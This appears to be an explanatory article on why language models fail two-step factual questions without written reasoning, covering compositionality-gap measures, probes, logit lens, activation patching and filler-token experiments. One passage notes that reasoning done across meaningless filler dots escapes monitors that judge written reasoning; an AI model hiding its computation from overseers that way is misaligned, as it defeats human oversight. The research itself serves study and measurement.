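# Correct intermediate results inside language models that answer multi-step questions wrongly

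## Two-step questions answered without written steps

A large language model is a program that continues text by assigning a probability to every word or word-piece that could come next. Given "The capital of France is", a competent model puts most of the probability on "Paris". Some questions require two facts. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a person would recall that John Lennon performed the song and then that Lennon married Yoko Ono. Models often complete such sentences correctly without writing any intermediate steps. They also get many wrong, including some for which the same model supplies both facts in separate prompts. In some of these failures, researchers can recover the name "John Lennon" from the model's internal numbers even though the model outputs the wrong spouse.

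Whether the model had the intermediate fact in any useful sense depends on how the researchers recovered it. The answer matters to anyone who judges a model's abilities by its test scores.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, built 82,020 questions of this form from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and the Imagine question is theirs. They call Imagine the source entity, John Lennon the bridge entity and Yoko Ono the target entity, which is simply the answer. Each lookup is a hop. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, use the same scheme for "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where Stevie Wonder is the bridge and his mother Lula the answer. They keep to facts with only one correct value, or one that is clearly the best known. (Lennon's first wife was Cynthia Powell, so the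 Imagine question needs that convention too.)

### Inside one run of a transformer

Almost every large language model is a transformer, a type of neural network whose layout limits when one fact can feed into another. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains transformers to non-experts. The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; one Llama model splits "Colosseum" into four. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers that each revise them. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, an output step called the unembedding uses the final vector to score every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

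Each layer consists of a multilayer perceptron, which works on each vector separately, and attention, which moves information between positions. The vector at one position can take in information only from earlier positions. Two positions therefore matter most in the Imagine question. At the token "Imagine", the vector can already include information from "the performer of", so a representation of Lennon can form there. The model makes its prediction at the last token, "is", so information built up at "Imagine" can affect the prediction only if it reaches "is".

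A language model uses the same number of layers for every question, whether it is completing "The spouse of John Lennon is" or answering the harder question about the spouse of the performer of Imagine. The models that Biran and colleagues tested have between 32 and 80 layers.

Biran and colleagues found the hops in roughly the expected order. On questions that the 40-layer LLaMA 2 13B got right, they could first read the bridge entity at the source token around layer 8 on average, and the answer at the last token around layer 17. This is probably not the only route. Biran and colleagues expect that there are others, and *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether hops line up with layers in this way.

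### Written steps and latent steps

Chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. Each run of a transformer produces one token, which is added to the input for the next run. If the model writes "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon" before looking up the spouse, Lennon's name becomes part of the input. The model then processes the name from the first layer, as it would in the prompt "The spouse of John Lennon is", and can use all its layers to look up the spouse.

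Latent reasoning is multi-step computation in hidden states, with no steps written out, so the bridge is not fed back in at the first layer. A hidden state at layer 20 can influence the layers above it, at its own position or at later ones, but it can't influence layer 5. The model therefore has to identify Lennon, move that information to the position of "is" and look up his spouse in a single pass through the layers.

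If the layers that can retrieve a person's spouse are mostly in the lower half of the stack, and information about Lennon reaches the token "is" only in the upper half, the model fails to retrieve his spouse, even though its weights store the marriage and a hidden state contains his name. Biran and colleagues offer this as a likely explanation of the failures they studied, saying that the model "runs out" of layers. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, cites similar work in which a model with too few layers ends the latent chain of reasoning early.

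Theorists have proved that written steps let a transformer of fixed depth solve problems it otherwise could not. According to *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), a transformer can gain depth only by producing a token and feeding it back in as input. Replacing the written steps with text that does not depend on their content lowers accuracy to the best that a shallow circuit could reach on the task. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that without written steps, a transformer of constant depth and constant-bit precision can solve only problems in AC⁰, a class that very shallow circuits of logic gates can handle. With T written steps, and vectors whose length grows with the logarithm of the input length, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve.

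These theorems concern inputs that grow without limit. A question with two lookups is very short, and no theorem rules out that 32 or 80 layers are enough to answer it. Experiments are needed to find out whether they are enough in a given model for a given pair of facts.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, compare written and latent steps inside DeepSeek V3, a model with public weights. They gave it short chains of equations in which each value depends on the one before. When the model had to answer at once, the values appeared at the answer position, with early ones in lower layers and the result in upper ones. When it wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it. They also tried filler tokens, placing 25 meaningless dots between question and answer. The values then spread out across the dots, with earlier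 values still in lower layers than later ones. Dots give the model more positions to compute in, but unlike a written value, they do not carry an intermediate result back to the first layer.

A model can answer a two-step question correctly without latent reasoning by taking a shortcut, such as a memorised association between the song "Imagine" and Yoko Ono that skips Lennon. Biran and colleagues therefore excluded any question where the model also gave the right answer to a shortened version like "The spouse of Imagine is".

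### Four tools for reading and changing hidden states

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's hidden states. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced it as a way to study what the separate layers of a network do. A researcher could collect the hidden states at the last token of several thousand song titles, label each by whether the performer is British, train the classifier on most of them and test it on the rest, including "Imagine". High accuracy means that a weighted sum of the values in a hidden state can pick out the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses that this does not show that the model depends on the property.

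The logit lens needs no training. It takes a hidden state from a middle layer, applies the model's own output step as though that layer were the last, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, applying the lens to the layer-20 state at "Tower" in a sentence about the Eiffel Tower puts "France" first and "Paris" third. For the Imagine question, a researcher would look for "John" or "Lennon" near the top of the list at the token "Imagine". The method works poorly in early layers, where the output step often can't yet decode the states. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a refinement called the Jacobian lens, which corrects for how the representation changes between layers.

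Patchscopes, a method from Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), inserts a hidden state into another prompt and lets the model describe it in words. Biran and colleagues used a prompt with a few entries like "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", followed by a placeholder, x. They replaced the hidden state of x with the one under study and counted a success if the model then named the bridge entity. In the original paper, states from the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" produced a description of Wales at the lowest layers and of Diana by layer 6. Ghandeharioun and colleagues caution that the layers above the insertion point keep computing and can add information that the inserted state did not contain. The name the model produces may therefore come partly from those later layers.

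Activation patching changes a model's internal states during a run to see how its answer changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a version in which a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal states, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites a chosen state with the one saved from the first run. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the replaced state carries information about which landmark the sentence concerns, and the model's answer depends on it.

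For the Imagine question, the saved state could come from the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Halo is", where the bridge is Beyoncé and the answer is Jay-Z. A switch from Yoko Ono to Jay-Z would suggest that the model uses the bridge, but would not prove it. The hidden state at the song's title encodes the title as well as the performer, so a memorised link from Halo to Jay-Z would produce the same switch. A cleaner test changes only the part of the state that represents the bridge.

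### Known separately, decodable, used

Three different findings can lie behind the statement that a model had the right intermediate fact and still answered wrongly.

The weakest evidence that a model found the intermediate result is that it answers each step correctly in a separate prompt. For example, it completes "The performer of Imagine is" with John Lennon and "The spouse of John Lennon is" with Yoko Ono, then fails on the combined question. Researchers call such a failure a compositionality gap. The two correct answers come from separate runs, so they give no direct evidence about the hidden states in the failed run. In that run, the hidden state at "Imagine" might encode the song, its year and its genre, but not its performer.

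A stronger finding is that the bridge is decodable during the failed run, meaning that a stated method recovers "John Lennon" from that run's hidden states. Biran and colleagues often did this with Patchscopes on questions whose hops the model had answered correctly one at a time. When Patchscopes found nothing, the bridge may still have been there, since the method also missed it in many runs that ended correctly. Brauer and colleagues found something similar when DeepSeek V3 had to add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. When it answered wrongly, both numbers were readable but their sum was absent.

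Even when Lennon's name can be read from the hidden state, that representation may have no effect on the answer. If a researcher replaces the Lennon part of the hidden state with a Beyoncé part and the model prints the same wrong spouse as before, the computation that produced the answer did not use the name. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary of the Jacobian lens work, compares such a representation to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it.

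In one experiment in the full paper, researchers showed a Claude model passages in Spanish and found the word "Spanish" readable in its hidden states at similar rates whatever the task. They then replaced that word with "French" in the hidden states. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model therefore used the readable word to answer the author question but not to continue the passage. It clearly still had information about the language when it wrote the continuation, presumably by a route that the swap didn't affect. If such an edit has no effect, that is evidence that the model didn't use the copy the researchers changed, but it cannot show that the model didn't use the information in another form.

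The strongest finding is that models use the intermediate result, since changing it changes the answer in the predicted way. With the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Anthropic could read "spider" partway through the computation, and replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. For a question about the spouse of the singer of "Imagine", the equivalent would be replacing Lennon with Beyoncé and getting Jay-Z. Yang and colleagues test separately whether a model recalls the intermediate result and whether stronger recall makes its answer more consistent with what it says when asked about that result directly. They found considerably better evidence for recall than for use.

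The answer has to change in the predicted way, because overwriting a hidden state with something arbitrary can ruin an answer without showing what the state was for. The bridge can also affect the output without the second hop taking place. *Opening the Black Box* describes failures where the intermediate entity outweighs the correct final one in the upper layers, so a model asked for a performer's spouse might print "John Lennon". Replacing Lennon with Beyoncé in such a run should change the output to "Beyoncé". Only a change to "Jay-Z" would show that the model had used the performer to find a spouse.

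## Behavioural tests: each fact known, the combination failed

Behavioural tests use only a model's outputs. Here, the model answers a two-hop question and, in separate prompts, the question for each hop. If it gets only the two-hop question wrong, a missing fact can't explain the mistake.

Press and colleagues (2022) introduced the compositionality gap as a measure of such failures in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*. The gap is the share of combined questions that a model gets wrong, among those whose component questions it answers correctly. Suppose a model is tested on 100 two-hop questions. It answers both component questions correctly for 78 of them, and answers the combined question correctly for 47 of those 78. It fails on the other 31, so the compositionality gap is 31/78, or about 40%. The remaining 22 questions don't count, because the model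 may lack one of the facts.

Press and colleagues tested GPT-3, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2020, on questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. According to Khandelwal and Pavlick's summary in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025), the models consistently failed to combine facts that they could supply one at a time. GPT-3 is obsolete, but researchers still use the measure, or at least its name.

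### One model, several gaps

Later studies calculate the gap in different ways. Suppose the model in the example also correctly answers 5 of the 22 combined questions where it missed a hop, by luck or a shortcut. It then has 52 right answers and 48 wrong ones in total.

In *AgentCoMa*, a test that combines common sense with arithmetic, Alazraki, Chen and colleagues (2025) subtract a model's accuracy on the combined questions from the percentage of questions for which it gets both steps right separately. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) count the same 31 failures as Press and colleagues but divide them by all the wrong answers. Khandelwal and Pavlick report the original fraction.

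| Measure | Calculation for the example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Press and colleagues, Khandelwal and Pavlick | 31 / 78 | 40% |
| Alazraki and colleagues | 78% − 52% | 26 percentage points |
| Meng and colleagues | 31 / 48 | 65% |

The subtraction can also hide failures, because lucky successes cancel them out. On Bamboogle, a set of two-step factual questions from Press and colleagues, Alazraki and colleagues found that models got both steps right 53% of the time and the combination right 52% of the time. They call that gap negligible. But they also found that a missing step accounted for a little over 80% of the failures, which leaves up to a fifth where the model knew both steps. A fifth of the 48% that failed is nearly 10% of all the questions. On the original measure the gap could therefore be as high as 18%. (This is a rough conversion, since the published figures are averages over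 16 models.)

### Answers that skip the bridge

Shortcuts make the gap look smaller than it is. Suppose 12 of the 47 successes in the example came from memorised links like the one between "Imagine" and Yoko Ono. Dropping those 12 questions leaves 35 successes and 31 failures, which raises the gap from 40% to 47%.

Models can also use shortcuts other than memorised links. If a question asks for the official language of the country where a film star was born, "English" will often be right whoever the star is. The wording can also reveal the answer, as when a question about the University of Chicago has "Chicago" as its answer. Biran and colleagues tried to detect shortcuts with shortened prompts such as "The spouse of Imagine is", but this odd wording might fail to trigger an association that the model uses when it answers the full question.

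Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, also tried to remove the opportunity for shortcuts. They built a dataset, SOCRATES, that excludes any question whose starting entity and final answer might have appeared together in training text. If no document mentions both the song and the spouse, the model can't have memorised a link between them. They also chose the relations and facts carefully and removed cases where a model might guess from frequency or exploit a partial match.

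The results depend heavily on the type of bridge. The best models correctly combined about 80% of the pairs of facts they could state separately when the bridge was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year, as in a question about who won a certain prize in the year someone was born. These correspond to gaps of about 20% and 95% on the measure of Press and colleagues.

An overall figure therefore reflects the mix of questions as much as the model. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) also notes that failures of this kind vary across domains and settings. In Khandelwal and Pavlick's tests, the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 failed on between 20% and 100% of the combinations whose hops it knew, depending on the task. It did not solve more combinations on the tasks where it knew more of the hops, and the correlation between the two was zero.

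Meng and colleagues found what looks like shortcut-taking in a different setting, where the prompt supplies the facts. They gave models two documents, sometimes in different languages, and a question that needed both. In one example, the models had to name the government position held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. An English document identifies her as Shirley Temple, and a French one gives her position, chief of protocol. The researchers dropped every question that the models could answer with one of the documents missing.

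Even so, Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, often answered the combined question correctly but then got the first sub-question wrong. When at least one document was in another language, this happened in 33% of its correct answers to Chinese questions, 25% for Arabic and 12% for English. When the question and all the documents were in English, it happened in 7%.

Two further experiments suggest that the model may have identified Temple even in those cases. Meng and colleagues deleted parts of the documents and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell. For these answers, the document containing the bridge accounted for at least a third of the drop, and usually for more than it did when the model got all three questions right. Adding other documents on similar topics also hurt accuracy more than adding unrelated ones. The model evidently drew on the passage about the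 bridge, even though it couldn't name the bridge when asked. So a wrong answer to a separate question is weak evidence that the model lacked the intermediate result when it answered the combined question.

### When the model must answer at once

Most of the research on compositionality gaps concerns latent reasoning, so the researchers stop the model from writing out any steps. Khandelwal and Pavlick showed each model ten solved examples in a bare question-and-answer format and then asked for the next answer. They measured the gap across model sizes on four tasks:

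- give the Spanish for a word's opposite
- add 100 to a number and double it
- name the capital of the country where a park lies
- give the birth year of a book's author

Larger models generally had a smaller gap. It fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, to 39% in the largest, with 405 billion. In OLMo 2, another open family, it fell from 74% at 1 billion parameters to 49% at 32 billion. The gains shrank as the models grew, and the version of the 405-billion-parameter Llama that Meta had trained to follow instructions did no better than the 70-billion-parameter model.

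A dataset from early 2026 guards against shortcuts by chaining unrelated facts, mostly through numbers. One question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86 and element 86 is radon, but hardly any text will connect the two. Other questions use a number to identify a US state by the order in which it joined the union, or a Nobel Prize or Oscar winner by year, and some then ask for the state's motto or the winner's birthday. Every type of question has many possible answers, so a model that always gave the most common one would score below 5%.

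Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answered 96.8% of the questions correctly when it could write out its reasoning, and it got 99.7% of the single hops right. Nearly all its failures without written reasoning must therefore be failures to combine facts it knew. The same check did not cover the other models, so some of their failures, especially those of the older models, may come from missing facts.

In the main test, the model saw solved examples (20 for Google's Gemini models) and then had to reply with only the answer. In one version, the question came with filler tokens, a count from 1 to 300. Gemini 3 Pro got 46% of two-hop questions and 18% of three-hop questions right without the filler, and 60% and 34% with it. With the filler, Claude Opus 4 went from 17% to 31% on two hops, but only from 5% to 7% on three. GPT-4, which dates from 2023, got 9.7% on two hops and 3.9% on three. On four hops,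 every model was at or near chance. Newer models were not always better, as Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4.

Repeating the question several times helped about as much as counting. Both give the model more token positions to compute in, as do the dots across which Brauer and colleagues decoded intermediate values. The benefit varies by model and task. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that a filler count from 1 to 100 improved many recent models' arithmetic, with the largest gains for Gemini 3 Flash and the Claude Opus models. GLM-5 showed no clear gain, and GPT-5.5 was already nearly perfect without filler.

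Hidden written reasoning may have inflated Gemini 3 Pro's scores. Google doesn't let users switch off the model's reasoning, so the tester supplied the beginning of each reply, limited the rest to 20 tokens and marked any response that came with reasoning as wrong. But the tester reached the model through OpenRouter, an intermediary service, which may sometimes have failed to pass on reasoning that did take place. The tester put the chance that this greatly inflated the scores at a little under 10%. One reason to doubt that it did is Gemini's poor performance on four-hop questions, where hidden reasoning would also have helped.

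A related pair of questions suggests that the order of the lookups matters more than their number. Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 both correctly gave the sum of uranium's atomic number and the mathematician Leonhard Euler's age at death in all 128 attempts. A model can retrieve those two facts in parallel and then add them. The harder question is which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Opus 4.5 failed all 128 attempts, while Gemini succeeded 20% of the time, or 80% with filler.

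The same drop appeared on larger sets of similar questions. Opus 4.5 got 85.7% right and Gemini 89% when the answer was the sum itself, but they got 7.3% and 36% when they had to turn the sum into the name of an element. This fits the idea that models run out of layers, since they can't look up the element until they have computed the sum.

Models find it much easier to look up facts in the prompt than to recall them. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) built chains of one to six facts from Wikidata, such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. For the test from memory, they kept only chains for which the model knew every fact, so the failure rate is the compositionality gap in the original sense. With reasoning off, versions of three large open models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, correctly answered between 37% and 64% of the two-hop questions, which is a gap of 36%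 to 63%. From four hops on, none got more than 12% right.

Detkov and colleagues then put the facts into the prompt, using invented names so that memory could not help, and mixed in 16 decoy chains. All three models now answered every two-hop question and at least 94% of the three-hop questions correctly. One likely reason is that the model can copy the next name from the prompt instead of retrieving each fact from its weights, where the computation may already have passed the relevant layers. Accuracy still fell on longer chains, with Kimi dropping to 58% at five hops and 29% at six. When the prompt used the real names, so that the models could also draw on memory, they answered between 36% and 71% of the six-hop questions correctly.

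Their filter against shortcuts is weaker than the one used for SOCRATES. They dropped a chain if Wikidata directly linked two of its non-adjacent entities, but two entities can appear together in many documents without a Wikidata link. Some of the successes from memory may therefore come from shortcuts, so the true gap may be somewhat larger.

Most tests of recall use real facts, which may have appeared in many combinations in a model's training data. Researchers can avoid this by training a model on invented facts, but the results depend on how they do so. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found, for instance, that models can combine two new facts without written steps if both appear in the same training document.

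### The newest models

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra far exceeds these limits. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, compares it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 newly written prompts, with at least 20 attempts at each. The prompts included an instruction to answer without reasoning, and OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens every time.

Four of the prompts ask the same question, each with one more step than the last. In the shortest, the model has to identify the inventor who gave Belgrade's airport its name, count the letters in his surname and name the element with that atomic number. Astra got this right every time and Sol 30% of the time. The second prompt replaces "Belgrade" with a description, the national capital farthest downstream on the Danube, and the scores fell to 70% for Astra and 0% for Sol. The third also replaces the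 Danube with the longest river flowing through Ulm, and Astra scored 62% and Sol 4%. The last also replaces Ulm with Albert Einstein's birthplace, and Astra scored 20% and Sol 0%.

The ladder partly makes up for the lack of single-hop tests. Astra never failed on the shortest version, so the added descriptions must cause its failures on the longer ones. Either it didn't know one of the new facts, which seems unlikely for Einstein's birthplace, or it couldn't fit in the extra steps. The post puts Astra's limit at roughly four to five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two to three. These are impressions from a small set of prompts, without error bars, but a difference between 100% and 30% over 20 attempts is unlikely to be due to chance.

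According to the post, Astra is a looped transformer, which sends its hidden states through the same layers more than once. A looped model could identify the bridge late in one pass and then look up the next fact in the early layers of the following pass. If so, the depth limit from the previous section would constrain Astra less. The post offers this as a hypothesis and reports that OpenAI instead attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model.

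Scores also jumped between models in a larger test suite. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a suite of 43 benchmarks that uses prompts and output restrictions to prevent written reasoning. It includes a lookup task with a variable number of hops. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 63% on this task, while Astra answered all 1,000 questions correctly, including those with ten hops. The suite lists the task under abstract reasoning, so the prompt probably supplies the facts. If so, the result is comparable to the easier half of Detkov and colleagues' experiment and doesn't show that Astra can recall ten facts in a row from memory.

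### When the model may write out its steps

With written reasoning, a model doesn't have to fit both hops into one pass, and it usually does better. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* reports that leading models did better with chain of thought than without it on the questions that Biran and colleagues built, though the difference may be shrinking as models grow. Khandelwal and Pavlick compared ordinary models with two reasoning models of the same generation, which could write up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning before answering. The gap fell from 41% for DeepSeek V3 to 31% for DeepSeek R1, and from 49% for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 18% for o4-mini. Little is public about how OpenAI built o4-mini, and Khandelwal and Pavlick are reluctant to say what caused the larger drop.

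Alazraki and colleagues allowed written reasoning throughout and still found a large gap. A typical AgentCoMa question lists 1 power drill, 6 hammers, 3 extension cords, 1 leaf blower and 7 screwdrivers, and asks how many items go into a cabinet for electrical equipment. The model must pick out the drill, the cords and the leaf blower, then add 1, 3 and 1 to get 5. When the two steps are tested separately, one sub-question asks which items are electrical, and the other names those items and asks for the total.

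Sixteen models with 3 billion to 141 billion parameters answered both sub-questions correctly 80% of the time on average, but the combined question only 51% of the time, which is the 29-point gap the paper reports. About three-quarters of the failures occurred on questions where the model had both steps right, so the gap on the original measure would be larger, roughly 46%. Across all 61 models in the study, the median was nearly 75% for both steps and 42% for the combined question. The gap was as large for reasoning models as for ordinary ones.

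People did not have this trouble. Forty-five crowdworkers without calculators or special training correctly answered 79% of the pairs of sub-questions and 83% of the combined questions. Different people answered the combined question and its parts, which may be why the first figure is slightly lower.

Alazraki and colleagues suggest that these failures occur because questions mixing commonsense with arithmetic are rare in training data, and models treat them as plain arithmetic. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the neurons that mattered for the combined questions overlapped 39% with those for the arithmetic step and only 3% with those for the commonsense step. Length is not the main cause. When the commonsense sub-questions were padded with the numbers from the combined question, most models did worse, but not nearly as badly as on the combined question. A shortage of layers is also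 a poor explanation, because the model can write down the list of electrical items before it adds anything.

That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. The method picks out neurons by their contribution to the correct answer. The combined question has the same answer as its arithmetic sub-question (5, in the example) and much the same wording, while the answer to the commonsense sub-question is a list of tools. Some of the difference in overlap would therefore appear even in a model that handled both steps properly.

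Meng and colleagues tested both conditions on their questions about pairs of documents. With an ordinary question-answering prompt, Gemma answered both sub-questions correctly in up to 18% of the cases where it got the combined question wrong. Telling it to think step by step fixed only some of these. When the researchers supplied the two sub-questions, had it answer them in order and then asked the full question again, the average score rose from 7% to 40%. This score measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. Part of the difficulty, then, is working out which steps a question needs, and a model that has to find them itself may write out the wrong ones.

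### The same wrong answer from different failures

In the tests with written reasoning, researchers can often see where the model went wrong. For example, if its list of electrical items includes the hammers, the first step failed. When the model has to answer at once, there are no written steps to check.

Suppose a model names the wrong spouse for the performer of Imagine. It may never have identified Lennon in that run, may have identified him too late to look up his spouse, or may have retrieved Ono before a stronger association overrode that answer. The compositionality gap counts each of these as one failure, so it doesn't show which occurred.

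A model could pass the separate test of the first hop every time and still never have the bridge when it needs it for the combined question, partly because the separate test is easier. In that test, the model can use all its layers to find Lennon's name, without leaving any for a second lookup.

A wrong answer sometimes suggests which intermediate result the model reached. A model that names Cynthia Powell, Lennon's first wife, has probably identified Lennon, and one that names Linda McCartney may have settled on the wrong Beatle. But a loose association between the song, the Beatles and their wives could produce either name without any lookup. Researchers have to examine the hidden states of the failed run to find out whether the model computed "John Lennon".

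## Reading intermediate facts from hidden states when the answer is wrong

### Better evidence for the first hop than for the second

In 2024, Yang and colleagues searched for both hops inside three LLaMA 2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used Wikidata facts to write 45,595 two-hop prompts covering 52 kinds of question, such as who the mother of a song's singer is, or which stock exchange lists the developer of a video game.

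If a model identifies the singer while processing "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", some trace of Stevie Wonder should appear by the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'". The researchers take the hidden state at the last token of that phrase and apply the logit lens. Their entity recall score is the logarithm of the probability that the lens gives to the first token of the bridge entity's name:

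entity recall = log softmax(LayerNorm(x) · W)ₜ

Here x is the hidden state at the chosen layer, LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies before its output step, and W is the unembedding matrix. Softmax turns the resulting values into probabilities, and t denotes the first token of "Stevie Wonder". A score of −3 means a probability of about 5%.

The score alone proves little, because "Stevie" might be fairly likely after any mention of a singer. The researchers compare it with the score for the same name in an altered prompt that mentions either the singer of "Thriller" or a plagiarist of "Superstition". If the model never identified Wonder, the original prompt would score higher about half the time. In the smallest model, at the best layer, the original prompt scored higher than the prompt with the other song 71% of the time and higher than the prompt with the plagiarist 63%. In the largest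 model, the figures were 78% and 76%.

To study the second hop, the researchers compare the model's predictions for the two-hop prompt with its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". If p₂ and p₁ are the two sets of next-token probabilities, then:

consistency = −½ H(p₂, p₁) − ½ H(p₁, p₂)

H is the cross-entropy, which is large when one distribution assigns low probability to outputs that are likely under the other. The score does not depend on whether the answer is true. A model that wrongly outputs Mary as the name of Wonder's mother in both cases is still using its stored information about him.

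The researchers then shifted the hidden state slightly in the direction that most increases the recall score, and checked whether consistency increased too. In a model with random weights, consistency increases half the time. In LLaMA 2 it increased in 64%, 65% and 61% of cases, from the smallest model to the largest, so scale did not improve the second hop, though it did improve the first.

Both tests succeeded together on roughly 40% of the prompts, against 25% by chance, but the rate varied widely between kinds of question. For the largest model, up to 12 of the 52 kinds passed a threshold of 64%, the rate expected if two independent hops each succeeded 80% of the time. Questions asking for the anthem of the country led by a certain president were one kind that passed in every model.

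These percentages are somewhat inflated, because they come from whichever layer did best, and some kinds of question have only 30 to 50 prompts. The criterion for success is also lenient, since it counts a rise in the probability of "Stevie" from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand. But Yang and colleagues may also have missed some second hops, because they changed only one layer at a time and looked for only one route.

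The larger problem for studying wrong answers is that the analysis pooled all the prompts, whether or not the model completed them correctly. If larger models recalled the bridge better but used it no better, they would produce many failures in which the bridge is still readable from the hidden states. Showing that this happens requires looking at the failures separately.

### Sums over meaningless dots

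Brauer and colleagues made that comparison in July 2026, in far larger models. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion. The researchers chose four tasks with an intermediate value that they could name in advance:

- one-fact addition, such as the age at which Mozart died (35) plus 93
- two-fact addition, such as the atomic number of tungsten (74) plus that of carbon (6)
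- letter position, such as the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana (Chandigarh)
- a system of equations, such as ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, followed by a request for 3da − 79 (the intermediate is da, which is 81)

The models had to answer at once, but in some conditions the prompt placed filler tokens between the question and the answer. Safety researchers had long worried about such fillers. Several methods for training and testing models rely on judging what they write, and *Let’s Think Dot by Dot* (2024) pointed out that nobody can judge reasoning done across dots by reading the dots. The concern was mostly theoretical then. According to *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, models released before 2024 could not use filler, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 45% to 51% with filler on a set of fairly easy competition mathematics problems.

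With the best filler, accuracy in Brauer and colleagues' experiments rose as follows.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | 54% → 72% | – |
| Two-fact addition | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter position | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% (easier version) |

Dots, counting and the alphabet helped about equally as filler on one-fact addition, but scrambled counting or letters helped about ten points less. Filler before the question did not help, as one would expect, since those positions can't take in information from a later question. DeepSeek V3's net gain on two-fact addition was small, but many individual answers changed. With counting as filler, 135 of the 1,500 questions went from wrong to right, while others went from right to wrong.

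Filler adds parallel computation but no depth, as *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* points out, so the large gain on the chained equations is surprising. Without filler, the answer position in DeepSeek V3 directs up to 16% of its attention to the question. With filler, that falls to 3–4%, and most of the difference goes to the filler dots, which attend to the question and one another. These patterns suggest that the gain may come partly from attending to the question repeatedly and having separate places to hold the values.

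### From hidden states to a list of words

To find out what the model computes over the filler, Brauer and colleagues built a decoding method that needs no training and no correct answers:

1. They run the model and save the hidden state at every layer and every filler position. Each state in DeepSeek V3 is a list of 7,168 numbers.
2. They apply the logit lens to the states in the upper half of the model, where it is more reliable. From each token's probability they subtract its average over all questions, which removes formatting marks and other tokens that always score highly.
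3. They add up each token's scores over all layers and positions, and keep the top 50.
4. They give this list to another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, and ask which numbers or things the first model was working on. This judge sees neither the question nor the answer.

One list from the paper begins with the Chinese character for boron, "Neptune", "filler", "93", a Chinese expression for "number five" and "5". The question was evidently about boron, element 5, and neptunium, element 93. "Californ" appears slightly lower. Californium is element 98, the sum of the two numbers, but it may be on the list only because it is another heavy element.

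On questions the models answered correctly, the Sonnet judge named the true intermediate in its top two guesses 82% to 94% of the time, depending on the task and model. For two-fact addition, both guesses had to be right. The researchers also checked, without a judge, whether the intermediate was among the top two numbers or words on the list. It was for 85% of the one-fact sums, 82% of the equations and about two-thirds of the letter questions. For two-fact addition, this check found both addends in 35% of cases for DeepSeek V3 and 74% for Kimi K2.

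When the method misses the middle value, it usually finds another step of the same calculation. In one example from the equations task, bec is 50, cad is 2bec − 21, and the model has to give 2cad − 29, so the steps are 50, 100, 79, 158 and 129. Across many such questions, the middle value (here 79) was among the top five numbers 95% of the time, and the next product (here 158) 86% of the time. The answer was in the top five in 65% of cases, and the starting value in only 22%, although the prompt states it. When the middle value did not rank first, the next product did two-thirds of the time.

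A judge might also guess the right numbers. When the researchers gave it the list from a different question, its accuracy fell to about 1% or less, so it does depend on the list. They then ran two finer tests on two-fact addition. When they removed every word and left only the numbers, Sonnet's accuracy on DeepSeek V3 fell from 82% to 36%, about the same as with no judge. When they kept the words but replaced the two true addends with random numbers, its accuracy fell from 82% to 39% on DeepSeek V3 and from 90% to 28% on Kimi K2.

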